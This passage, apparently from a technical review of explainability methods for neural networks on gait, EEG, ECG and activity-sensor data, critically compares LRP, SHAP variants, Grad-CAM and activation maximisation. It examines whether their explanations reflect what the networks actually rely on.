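Small differences in marker position could also help a network tell people apart by their joint angles, because all of a person's strides came from one session and the same assessor attached that person's markers. The researchers standardised each trial's angles separately, which removes a constant shift but not a change in the shape of a curve. Marker positions would affect the network only through the ankle, knee and hip curves, so the relevance map of a network that relied on them would still look like a map of gait.

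In a follow-up, *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2019) explained classifiers that separated 132 patients with hip, knee or ankle disorders from 62 healthy people. They asked a clinical expert to interpret the average relevance, and compared it with a statistical test that finds where the force curves of two groups differ. Both checks supported the explanations, but the test finds differences in the data, and a network may use only some of them. The systematic review *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis* lists relevance scores as the only interpretability measure for either study.

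### Imagined movement in brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. When a person imagines moving a hand, a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second changes over the motor cortex, mainly on the opposite side of the head. *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (Sturm, Bach and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to explain an EEG network with LRP. Five people imagined moving the right hand or a foot, and another five the left or right hand. The network, which was neither recurrent nor convolutional, took the strength of the rhythm at 301 time points and 58 or 118 electrodes, passed these values through a layer of 500 units, and computed a score for each of the two movements.

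The researchers averaged the relevance over time and drew it on an outline of the head to see whether it fell on the expected brain areas. They compared these maps with common spatial patterns, a standard method that finds combinations of electrodes whose signal strength differs most between two movements. For the person in their example, the average map for each hand looked very similar to the corresponding spatial pattern, with relevance over the motor cortex on one side.

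The comparison was made by eye for only one person, on whom both methods worked well. The network classified 94 percent of this person's trials correctly, and a classifier based on common spatial patterns classified 96 percent correctly. Over all ten people, the network averaged 75 percent and the spatial-pattern classifier 82 percent. For another person, the network reached only 57 percent and the spatial-pattern classifier 81 percent, so the two must have used that person's signal differently.

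Single-trial maps are more informative. When the network was confident and correct, the relevance fell on small areas over the motor cortex. When it was wrong or unsure, some relevance moved to the front and back of the head, which Sturm and colleagues attribute to eye movements and visual activity. A method that always marked the motor cortex could not have produced this difference. They did not test whether eye movements caused the errors, for example by removing the frontal electrodes.

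### The argument from domain knowledge

The reasoning in these studies is that specialists know which parts of a signal carry the information, the explanation marks those parts, and so the explanation reflects what the network does. This conclusion needs another premise, that the network relies on the same parts as the specialists. But that is what researchers compute the explanation to find out. Whether a map looks right depends on the network as well as on the method:

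| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses physiology | Looks right | May look right by chance |
| Network uses an artefact | Looks wrong | May look right by chance |

A map that looks right is thus compatible with three of the four cases. It is stronger evidence for the method when an unfaithful method would be less likely to mark the same region. A method is unlikely to mark the one expected electrode out of 64 by chance, but many methods will mark the tallest peak in a signal.

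Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, set up a check with such a small target. Every heartbeat leaves a trace in the EEG, which is strongest at the electrodes closest to the heart. They trained a transformer to detect heartbeats from 64 electrodes, and LRP assigned all the relevance to the one closest to the heart, at the lower back of the head. It did so in all five training runs, although the sign of the relevance sometimes flipped between runs. The result supports using LRP to locate the important electrode, but not to tell whether its signal counts for or against a prediction.

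*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of six pretrained EEG models, calls relevance on appropriate regions necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy decoding. It is necessary for trusting the network but not for trusting the explanation, because if a network relies on eye movements, a faithful explanation has to place relevance on inappropriate regions.

### A network that may have followed the eyes

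Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues found a likely case of this when they trained the same kind of transformer to tell left from right fist movements, real or imagined. A target on the left or right of a screen showed people which fist to use, so they may have looked towards it. Two of the five networks correctly classified more than 70 percent of trials from new people, averaged over both classes. The other three did little better than guessing, and their relevance was concentrated on electrodes near the eyes.

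The successful networks had one-sided maps, as an expert would expect for a task about left and right. But the most relevant electrodes were closer to the brain area for eye movements than to the area for the hand. The researchers therefore suspected that these networks also relied on eye movements, and retrained the model 20 times without ten electrodes from this region. Average accuracy fell from 66 to 58 percent. With only those ten electrodes, accuracy was 64 percent, so they carry most of the usable information. The experiment does not show whether this information comes from eye movements, and it had no control that removed ten other electrodes.

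The same study includes a deletion test that requires no assumptions about the brain. On the best network, the researchers replaced the signals of ten electrodes, one after another, with the trial's average signal value. The network's score moved towards the opposite answer by an average of 0.80 when they replaced electrodes in order of LRP relevance, 0.34 in order of gradient times input, and 0.05 in random order. The effect varied widely between trials and the test covered only one network, but it is stronger evidence for LRP than any map's resemblance to physiology.

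### Explanations that follow the peaks

An attribution method biased towards strong signals will appear correct whenever the expected region contains a peak. Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are suited to testing for this bias because medical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat indicates each condition, and that part can be tall or almost flat. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on four CNNs, each trained to detect one condition from ECGs. It measures each method's coverage, the share of positive relevance that falls in the region specified by the guidelines.

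In the two bundle branch blocks, where the signal is delayed on one side of the heart, the region is the tall central spike of the heartbeat. In atrioventricular block, it is the low stretch before the spike. In ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, it is the low stretch after the spike. The table includes the coverage from using the size of the signal itself as the explanation.

| Explanation | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia |
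|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 97.0% | 93.9% | 50.4% | 4.6% |
| LRP with SIGN | 87.0% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 63.8% |
| Size of the signal | 60.7% | 46.5% | 12.2% | 35.1% |
| Random | 31.9% | 31.9% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

LRP with the epsilon rule gave excellent results on bundle branch blocks but did far worse than chance on ischaemia. Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. The epsilon rule tends to give little relevance to readings near zero, and its relevance had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with the size of the signal. SIGN replaces each reading at the input with its sign, plus or minus one, so a low stretch can receive as much relevance as a peak.

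Gumpfer and colleagues argue that one network cannot account for both 4.6 and 63.8 percent. However, the two versions of LRP measure slightly different things. Measured against zero, a flat stretch contributes almost nothing, even if the network would react strongly to a change in it. A reader who sees 4.6 percent may conclude that the network ignores this stretch, which would be wrong if the network relies on its flatness. SIGN's higher coverage does not prove that SIGN is faithful either, because the researchers did not test which regions the networks use.

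Gait studies may have the same problem. Rescaling puts the channels on a comparable scale, but some readings within each curve remain close to zero and receive little relevance, however important they are.

The bias also undermines the way Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues scored explanations in *What does my network learn?* (2025). They trained two kinds of CNN on EEG responses to pictures and sounds, and both reached similar accuracy. They then measured each network's interpretability by correlating its attributions with the EEG signal. They treated a higher correlation as better, whereas Gumpfer and colleagues regard a high correlation with signal size as a warning sign. Such a correlation may make an attribution easier to recognise, but it is not evidence that the network relies on the marked parts.

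### Simulated brain signals with known sources

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, avoided relying on physiology by simulating the EEG. They placed a signal source at a chosen point in a model of the head, calculated how it would spread to 62 electrodes, and added noise at five levels. Each simulated recording lasted one second. They then trained a CNN with six convolutional layers on each of three tasks:

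- **Timing:** four classes of brief voltage changes, which differed in when they occurred, their direction or their source.
- **Frequency:** four classes of short bursts, each in a different frequency band.
- **Location:** two classes, with the source in the left or right half of the brain.

With the least noise, the networks classified 98 to over 99 percent of the recordings correctly. With the most noise, accuracy fell to 74 percent for timing (guessing would give 25 percent), 42 percent for frequency (25 percent) and 72 percent for location (50 percent).

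The researchers compared twelve methods. For timing and frequency, they measured how much of the relevance fell where the planted signal was. For location, they measured how closely the relevance matched the signal's spread over the scalp, since every source reaches all electrodes to some degree. They also checked how much the explanations changed when they randomised the network's weights and, separately, the class labels. The table gives results for some of the methods.

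| Method | Finding the signal in time | Finding its location | Map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient times input | Best | Good | Very different |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Among the best, except in strong noise | Very different |
| Gradient saliency | Good | Good | Similar |
| ScoreCAM, Grad-CAM++ | Poor | Among the best | Similar |

Finding a known source is not enough to validate an explanation method. ScoreCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM, located the source well but produced similar maps when the network had learned nothing. Gradient saliency, the most common method in the reviewed EEG studies, has the same weakness. Grad-CAM localises poorly in time because pooling merges neighbouring time points before the last convolutional layer.

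Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT or LRP. The good results for LRP and gradient times input are not independent, since the two methods are nearly equivalent on this type of network. The test also could not detect the bias that Gumpfer and colleagues found. Every class contained an added wave or burst, and no class was recognisable by a flat stretch, so the test did not penalise methods that favour strong signals. In the frequency task, the correct answer was the time and place of the burst, so a method could get a perfect score without indicating which frequency the network had recognised.

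At the highest noise level, a poor match with the planted signal may be due to the network, because it chooses the wrong frequency band in more than half of the recordings and so has not reliably found the signal. The weight check does not have this problem, but it can only show that a method fails. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its maps would change completely with the weights, even though they would be meaningless.

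### Twelve methods on ninety ECG networks

The largest recent test on real recordings combines the weight check with three other experiments. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten CNNs that differed only in their random starting weights. They then applied twelve attribution methods, including gradient times input and DeepLIFT but not LRP, to recordings from patients the networks had not seen.

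The methods agreed poorly with each other unless they were closely related. A single method also gave different explanations for networks trained on the same data. The average correlation between two such explanations was 0.52, ranging by method from 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient saliency over many noisy copies of the input. A heatmap from one network is therefore weak evidence about the disease, although low agreement does not prove that a method is wrong, because the networks may have learned to use different parts of the heartbeat.

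For the weight check, Arends and colleagues took a network that detects atrial fibrillation and randomised its layers one by one, starting at the output. All the explanations changed quickly in the first three steps, as the network lost its accuracy. Most ended up unrelated to the originals, but those from SmoothGrad, gradient saliency and guided backpropagation still resembled them somewhat with every layer randomised.

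In the deletion test, the researchers replaced the top-ranked 30 percent of the readings in 30 steps with values interpolated from neighbouring readings plus some noise. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of healthy and ill patients and 0.5 for guessing. The area started above 0.95 and fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, 0.65 for gradient saliency, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP, and 0.75 for most other methods. For Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the classification depended little on the readings that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

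SmoothGrad thus did best in the deletion test and was among the worst in the weight check. One reason may be that the deletion test adds noise to the signal, and SmoothGrad measures the network's sensitivity to small changes around noisy copies of that signal. Occlusion had a similar advantage in the deletion test on film reviews. An explanation can also depend partly on the signal's shape, and so change little when the weights are randomised, while still marking readings that the network needs.

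Arends and colleagues did not include a random control, but a smaller ECG study, *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, did. Removing the 20 percent of features with the highest attribution lowered the network's confidence by 42.6 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for features removed by random attribution. The study also found that 61.4 percent of the importance fell on the central spike of the heartbeat, which it describes as matching clinical expectations. The difference from the random control is better evidence than this match, since a method that merely follows the signal's peaks would also mark the spike.

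## SHAP in activity recognition from body and home sensors

Activity recognition means working out from sensor readings what a person is doing, such as walking, cooking or climbing stairs. Researchers often use SHAP to explain networks for this task. In its basic form, SHAP runs the network many times with different parts of the signal replaced. The researcher has to choose how to divide the signal into parts and what to replace them with, and different choices can give different explanations of the same network. Applied studies often don't report these choices, so readers can't tell how much the conclusions depend on them.

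### The Shapley value of a segment

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are parts of the input, and the winnings are the change in the network's output. Suppose a window of accelerometer data consists of M segments, and f(S) is the output when only the segments in a set S are present. The Shapley value of segment i is then

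φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of segments that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of segments in S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the fraction of all orderings of the segments in which exactly the segments in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in output when segment i is added to S.

For example, a network gives a probability of 0.9 that a window with segments A, B and C shows walking, and 0.2 when all three are missing. With one segment present, the probability is 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. With two present, it is 0.9 for A with B, 0.5 for A with C, and 0.3 for B with C. The table shows the calculation for A.

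| Segments already present | Output without A | Output with A | Change | Weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.20 |

The weighted changes add up to 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.25 for B and 0 for C, and the three values sum to 0.7, the full change from 0.2 to 0.9.

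On its own, A raises the output by 0.3 and B raises it by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.7. The Shapley values split the extra 0.3 equally, so A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.25. A reader who sees only these two values can't tell how much of the effect comes from the combination, because a network that added 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B would get the same explanation.

### Segments, samples and replacement values

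Trying every combination of three segments takes eight runs of the network, and each further segment doubles the number. Ten segments take 1,024 runs, and 30 take more than a billion. Each window in UCI HAR, a widely used collection of smartphone recordings, has 128 time points and nine channels, or 1,152 values, far too many to try every combination. SHAP programs therefore usually run the network on only a random sample of the combinations.

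In *timeXplain*, Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) warn against using too few or too many segments. A long segment can contain several separate patterns, but SHAP gives it only one value. If B and C in the example formed a single segment, it would get 0.25, and C would share the credit although it has no effect. With many short segments, values estimated from a limited sample of combinations are noisy. Mujkanovic and colleagues used at most 30 segments and 1,000 random combinations per explanation. They based the number of segments on preliminary experiments and left a general rule to future work.

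Most networks can't process a signal with a gap in it, so something has to stand in for a missing segment. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe six options:

- zeros
- the average of all recordings at the same time point
- one average over all recordings and time points
- random noise around either of these averages (two options)
- the same stretch of another recording

Replacing a segment of the signal with zeros can create sudden jumps at its edges. Averages soften the jumps, but such stretches may never have appeared in the network's training data. Values from another recording are realistic, but the explanation depends on which recording is used. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore averaged over ten recordings from each class.

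The replacement also determines what SHAP compares the input with. A motion sensor gives an almost constant signal when a person stands still, so if the replacement is a constant, SHAP explains why the network chose walking over something like standing. If the replacement is segments from recordings of running, SHAP explains why the network chose walking over running.

*MotionBench-XAI* (2026) compares replacement values for KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model. The score is a correlation that is higher when the attributions better predict how the output changes as inputs are replaced. The table shows results for two models on CARE-PD, a collection of gait recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, and for PTB-XL, a collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs).

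| Replacement value | Gait model A, time windows | Gait model B, time windows | ECG, time windows | ECG, whole leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Drawn from the data | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Changing only the replacement value moves the score for gait model B from 0.46 to 0.95, but hardly affects the score for the ECG windows. Values drawn from the data do best on time windows and worst on whole ECG leads, so a researcher can't assume that one replacement value suits every task. Computing the score also involves replacing inputs, so an explanation may score well partly because it resembles the test, as occlusion did on the film reviews.

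### KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

KernelSHAP runs the network on a sample of combinations and fits a linear equation to the outputs, with one coefficient per segment. Combinations with almost all or almost no segments present get the most weight. If the sample includes every combination, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the example, the equation starts at 0.2 and adds 0.45 if A is present and 0.25 if B is present. For A alone, it predicts 0.65 instead of the network's 0.5 because a linear equation can't represent the joint effect of A and B.

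DeepSHAP works only on neural networks. It compares the input with each of several background recordings using DeepLIFT's backward pass, then averages the results. This is much faster than KernelSHAP and gives a value for every reading, but the values only approximate Shapley values. On an LSTM, they also depend on how the implementation divides credit at the gates, which is also how the four LRP rules differ.

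GradientSHAP is a randomised form of integrated gradients. It picks a background recording and a random point on the line between that recording and the real input, often after adding a little noise. It then multiplies the output's gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the background, and averages the results over many draws. It needs no special rule for gates, but it evaluates the network on blends of two recordings, which may not resemble any real movement.

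The three versions can therefore disagree even when they use the same background recordings. A paper that reports only "SHAP values" leaves out which approximation produced them.

### Smartphones, a smart home and an exoskeleton

Liu, Perumal and colleagues (2024) trained a network with convolutional and LSTM layers on UCI HAR and explained it with KernelSHAP and LIME. The review *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes their study. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) explains an LSTM that recognises household activities. *Deep Learning for Human Locomotion Analysis in Lower-Limb Exoskeletons* (Coser, Tamantini and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP to decide which sensors a wearable robot needs.

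| Study | Explained network | Data | SHAP version | Replacement value | Check of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, as reviewed by Kundu and colleagues | CNN-LSTM | Smartphone motion sensors | KernelSHAP | Not given | None described |
| Das and colleagues | LSTM | 33 sensors in one home | Not stated | Not stated | Does it name a sensor near the activity? |
| Coser and colleagues | LSTM and CNN-LSTM | Motion sensors on leg and trunk | Not stated | Not stated | Retraining with fewer sensors |

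Liu and colleagues concluded from their SHAP plot that a few features dominate the predictions and that some pairs interact strongly. Kundu and colleagues identify the dominant features only as numbers 0 to 4, so a reader cannot learn from them how the network recognises walking. KernelSHAP returns one value per feature and none for pairs, so it is unclear how the researchers calculated the interactions. A deletion test with a random control could have checked whether the network relies on these five features.

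Das and colleagues used 92 days of recordings from a home with 28 motion sensors, three door sensors and two thermometers. Their LSTM received the state of every sensor in each of 30 minutes, or 990 values, and chose among ten activities. It recognised an average of 67 percent of the examples of each activity. They turned the three most important inputs into a sentence, such as one giving movement in the shower area as the reason for predicting that the resident was bathing.

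They compared SHAP with LIME and with Anchors, which searches for a short if-then rule that almost always leads to the same prediction. LIME often gave importance to the same sensor over many consecutive minutes but reported only single moments, so they developed LIME+, which reports how long the sensor mattered. It counts the neighbouring minutes in which the sensor's contribution stays within two standard deviations of its average.

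Das and colleagues called an explanation accurate if at least one of its three inputs came from a sensor near the activity. SHAP did best, with 92 percent of 167 explanations accurate, and LIME did worst. The researchers say this measures whether an explanation is credible, not whether it captures the network's inner workings. In their review, Kundu and colleagues describe LIME+ as locally faithful to the network, but Das and colleagues did not test this.

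The criterion is also easier to meet for some activities than for others. Eight of the 33 sensors count as near for taking medicine, so three different sensors picked at random would pass 58 percent of the time. Only one counts as near for work, so three random sensors would pass 9 percent of the time. SHAP's 92 percent is well above both, but a method that listed the most active sensors would probably score well too. A faithful explanation can also fail the criterion. One SHAP explanation for sleep listed a closed pantry door, no movement near the fridge and a low temperature by the kitchen. Das and colleagues counted it as inaccurate, but a network could well recognise sleep from the lack of activity in the rest of the home.

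They then asked 144 people to imagine monitoring an elderly patient from a distance. For 84 percent of the activities, participants preferred an explanation to the label alone. SHAP and Anchors also increased their confidence in the system's tracking. Every prediction in the study was correct and every explanation had passed the credibility check, so the results don't show whether explanations help people notice the network's many errors.

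Coser and colleagues used recordings of 21 people walking on level ground, ramps and stairs. Four motion units, on the foot, shank, thigh and trunk, each measured acceleration and rotation on three axes. They compared eight types of network on half-second windows, always testing on a person left out of training. The LSTM identified the terrain with 94 percent accuracy and the CNN with 92 percent. The LSTM was also best at estimating the slope of a ramp. For stair height, a CNN-LSTM had an average error of 15.65 millimetres and the LSTM 15.97. Coser and colleagues call this difference significant, but their p-value of 0.32 does not support that.

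In the SHAP plots for terrain, the foot sensors ranked highest, followed by the thigh, the shank and the trunk. Coser and colleagues found this plausible because the foot touches the ground and the trunk mainly keeps the body stable. For slope and stair height, the most important channel was the foot's rotation in the walking direction.

The researchers also retrained the networks with one, two, three and four motion units, added in SHAP order. For terrain, four units were significantly better than one or two, but not significantly better than three, so they removed the trunk unit. This test is more than most applied studies do, and it supports the practical decision. However, it is weak evidence for the SHAP explanation, because a retrained network can learn to use whatever sensors remain. The researchers also didn't test another order. Four units allow only 15 combinations, so they could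 have trained the other 11 to check whether the SHAP order was the best one.

Some studies of movement do test the trained network itself. *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (2026) reports a deletion test on body-joint data. Removing the joints and moments that SHAP ranked highest lowered the network's confidence more than removing those that Grad-CAM ranked highest. A version of SHAP smoothed over time did best. Kundu and colleagues describe a similar check in which Tempel, Ihlen and colleagues (2025) altered selected joints in a graph network's input and found that the network's sensitivity matched the SHAP values. In *Unified Time Series Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Bragança (2025) removed important inputs to two deep networks and a tree-based model for heartbeat data, and concluded that SHAP was more faithful and stable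 than LIME and gradient saliency.

### SHAP on concepts instead of segments

Segments are a poor choice of player if the network uses a property of the whole window, such as its average level. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that removing a spike also changes the signal's frequencies. If the network relies on those frequencies, SHAP will credit the spike. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, therefore calculate Shapley values for properties that they call concepts. They split a signal into six parts:

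signal = trend + bias + scale × (slow changes + variance × fast changes)

The trend is a straight line, the bias is the average level, and the scale is the largest remaining deviation. The variance describes how the size of the fast fluctuations changes over time.

Six concepts have only 64 combinations, so Jutte and colleagues could calculate the Shapley values exactly. To remove a concept, they replaced it with the same concept from a training window, rebuilt the signal and ran the network on it. They repeated this with 100 training windows, 25 for each activity, and averaged the outputs.

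Jutte and colleagues applied the method to ten recurrent networks that distinguished standing, walking, sitting and lying from one accelerometer axis above the right knee. The networks, a simpler relative of the LSTM, had an average accuracy of 76 percent. Bias and scale were the most important concepts. The researchers found this reasonable because the average level reflects the angle of the sensor, and walking produces larger movements than the other activities.

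Unlike a strip of coloured time points, this explanation shows which properties of the signal mattered. But Jutte and colleagues checked it only against intuition, and they chose by eye settings such as the window length used to compute the variance. The choice of concepts also affects the conclusion. For one window, scale was the most important of the six concepts. When they split the same window into wavelet components, which separate coarse from fine detail, the coarse component ranked first and the component with the fast oscillation scored low. They suspect that the wavelets spread the amplitude over several components. The wavelet explanation does not show that the size of the movement mattered.

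Swapping concepts can also create signals that no person would produce, such as the knee angle of someone lying down combined with the large movements of walking.

### Eight ways to cut a signal

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, tested how much SHAP's settings affect its explanations. They calculated Shapley values by random sampling for four classifiers on five datasets, including hand gestures recorded with an accelerometer and a weightlifting exercise. One classifier was a deep CNN, and none was an LSTM. They compared eight ways of dividing the signal into segments. The simplest makes all segments equally long, and the other seven divide the signal at points where it changes.

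For most combinations of classifier and dataset, the choice of segmentation method made little difference. Equal-length segments were usually as good as the others or better, and they require no computation. Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method of finding them. They give better evidence that the method matters little than that the number matters, because they compare methods and replacement values but do not show scores for different numbers of segments. The warning from Mujkanovic and colleagues does give a reason to expect that the number matters.

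The researchers also found a problem with giving every time point the value of its whole segment. Suppose segment A in the earlier example has 50 time points and segment B has 10. If each point in A gets 0.45 and each point in B gets 0.25, the points' values no longer add up to the segments' values, and a deletion test will replace all of A before any of B. Dividing each segment's value by its length gives 0.009 per point in A and 0.025 per point in B, so the test starts with B. This correction improved the scores in most cases, especially when the segments differed greatly in length. It makes practically no difference when the segments are equally long.

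To score the explanations, Papadeas and colleagues used two procedures that both replace important time points:

- **InterpretTime** replaces them with noise or averages and measures the loss of confidence. It ignores points with negative attributions.
- **AUC Difference** uses values from the average signal of an opposing class. It measures how fast confidence falls as important points disappear, and how fast it rises when they are put back into the opposing signal. It ranks points by the size of their attribution, whether positive or negative.

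The procedures gave conflicting results in some cases about whether SHAP itself should use zeros or the average training signal as its replacement value. The table shows three such cases. MiniRocket is a fast classifier that applies many convolution kernels and a linear model.

| Classifier and data | Better value for SHAP, by AUC Difference | Better value for SHAP, by InterpretTime |
|---|---|---|
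| MiniRocket, arm movements | Average | Zero |
| MiniRocket, weightlifting | Average | Zero or average, depending on the test's own replacement value |
| Deep CNN, brightness of stars | Little difference for most segmentations | Zero if the test uses the overall mean, average if it uses the local mean |

Papadeas and colleagues traced the disagreement on the arm movements to an unexpected rise in accuracy. As InterpretTime replaced more of the signal, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly and then rose again, so the explanation based on the average signal got a low score. The procedure is based on the assumption that a network gets worse as it loses information, which did not hold for this classifier.

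Papadeas and colleagues suggest that InterpretTime may be reliable only for networks trained with added noise, a step the original procedure requires but they left out. The omission could explain the disagreements, but few applied studies train their networks with added noise. Overall, Papadeas and colleagues favour the average over zero, though the two usually performed about equally well. The cases in the table show that a researcher could reach either conclusion by choosing the test.

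### Conclusions that depend on unreported settings

In the smart-home study, explanations from SHAP and Anchors included the absence of movement as well as its presence, while those from LIME included only movement. Das and colleagues interpret this as a difference in what the methods treat as important, but it could also be a difference in replacement values. If an inactive sensor has the value zero and zero also stands for "missing", removing that sensor changes nothing and its Shapley value is always zero. SHAP probably used another replacement value here, since some inactive sensors had nonzero Shapley values. LIME's explanations may have favored active sensors because of how the program altered its inputs.

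The running time reported for SHAP in that study, 695 seconds per explanation compared with 6 for LIME, also depends on the settings. It grows with the number of combinations and background recordings, and Das and colleagues report neither number. With fewer of either, SHAP would have been faster and noisier, so the trade-off they report between accuracy and speed applies only to their configuration.

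For the exoskeleton, the comparison between acceleration and rotation depends most on the choice of replacement value. An accelerometer measures gravity even at rest, so one axis can have a large constant value. Unless the researchers centred the data first, replacing that axis with zero removes both gravity and movement, while replacing it with its mean removes only the movement. Rotation averages close to zero during steady walking, so the choice matters much less for rotation. The ranking also depends on how Coser and colleagues combined the values over time, which they do not explain. If a channel contributes 0.3 at one moment and −0.3 at another, its total is zero when the signs are kept and 0.6 when they are ignored.

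The importance of features 0 to 4 in the smartphone study also depends on an unknown background. Coser and colleagues measured the accuracy of the exoskeleton network with three motion units directly, so no SHAP setting affects it.

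## Activation maximisation on sensor signals and text

SHAP and the other attribution methods need a recording or a sentence to explain, whereas activation maximisation needs only the trained network. It generates an input that makes a chosen neuron's activation or class score as high as possible, and researchers treat this input as showing what the network has learned. With images, the input can resemble a ladybird or the texture of fur, but with sensor signals it is usually noise until researchers constrain the search. It is then hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the constraints.

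### The objective and the search

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard objective for a class. The search looks for the input x that maximises

log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the class. The second term is a penalty on large input values. It is the sum of the squared input values multiplied by λ, a number that the researcher chooses.

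Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021) explain in *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* why many researchers maximise the raw class score instead of the probability. The softmax function turns a network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the search can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the score of another. For example, if two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 percent. Lowering the second score to −4 raises this to 99.8 percent, although the input contains no more evidence for the first class.

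The search itself is gradient ascent, which resembles training except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes:

1. Start from random values or from a real recording.
2. Run the network and compute the score minus the penalty.
3. Compute how steeply this result rises or falls with each input value.
4. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the result.
5. Repeat until the result stops improving or a fixed number of steps is over.

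The toy network from the first section adds the reading at point 1 to three times the reading at point 4. With λ = 0.5, a step size of 0.5 and a starting signal of (1, 1, 1, 1), the search moves to (1, 0.5, 0.5, 2), then to (1, 0.25, 0.25, 2.5), and approaches (1, 0, 0, 3). These four values are the network's weights, so the method recovers them in this example. In a deep network, the search may stop at different inputs depending on where it starts.

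### Why the result is noise without a penalty

Without the penalty, every step in the toy example adds 0.5 to point 1 and 1.5 to point 4, and the search never ends. Points 2 and 3 keep their starting values because they don't affect the activation. If the search starts from random noise, the noise remains at such points.

The unlimited growth also occurs in trained networks. In *Research on Complex Activity Recognition in Industrial Domains*, Yoshimura (2023) applied the plain method to a network that recognises activities from accelerometer data. The generated signal reached about 10 G and activated the chosen unit about 15 times as strongly as real data did.

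A deep network can also respond strongly to many tiny changes at once. Suppose a signal has 500 readings, and raising any one of them by 1 moves the score by 0.2, up for some readings and down for others. Changing every reading by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score then increases it by 10. If that direction alternates from one reading to the next, the result looks like noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe this problem for images in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. Gradients often vary sharply from pixel to pixel, while natural images mostly vary slowly. They connect this problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost invisibly to make a network misclassify them.

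### What the constraints do

The squared penalty pulls all values towards zero but does not target fast variation. Smoothing replaces every reading, after each step, with a weighted average of the readings around it. This removes fast changes whether or not the network depends on them.

Total variation is a gentler alternative. It penalises the differences between neighbouring readings, so a jump can remain if it raises the score by more than it adds to the penalty. In the toy example, a penalty of half the sum of these differences changes the result from (1, 0, 0, 3) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5). The signal is smoother, but points 2 and 3 are now 0.5 even though they do not affect the network's output. A reader could easily mistake this plateau for something the network has learned.

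Clamping cuts off values outside a set range. Pixel brightness naturally lies between 0 and 255, but Yoshimura points out that accelerometers have no equally useful limit, because the largest value a sensor can measure is far above anything in normal movement. A tighter limit doesn't suit every unit, because units differ in their sensitivity to amplitude.

A frequency-domain search describes the signal as a sum of waves, adjusts the waves instead of the individual readings, and converts them back into a signal before each run of the network. Zhu and Cangelosi use this on images to suppress fast variation. The search also has to limit the high-frequency waves or adjust them in smaller steps, because plain gradient ascent takes the same path in both descriptions if the conversion preserves distances. On time series, the result tends to look periodic even if the network responds to a single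 event, because each wave extends over the whole recording.

### Sequence Dreaming on engine data

Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, combined several of these constraints in a method they call Sequence Dreaming. They tested it on FordA, a public dataset of car engine recordings with two classes, one for anomalies. The dataset has 3,601 training series and 1,320 test series, each with 500 time points. Their network was a residual CNN, in which shortcuts let the signal skip groups of layers. It correctly classified 99 percent of the training series and 95 percent of the test series.

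Sequence Dreaming sets a target for the class score and penalises the distance from it, rather than pushing the score as high as possible. The target is the centre of the class's activations for a typical member of the class, or two or three times the average activation for a maximising example. The objective also penalises large values, total variation and the average jump between neighbouring readings. Between steps, the method blurs and clamps the series, and adds random noise if the search gets stuck. The search usually starts from a real series whose activations are close to the average.

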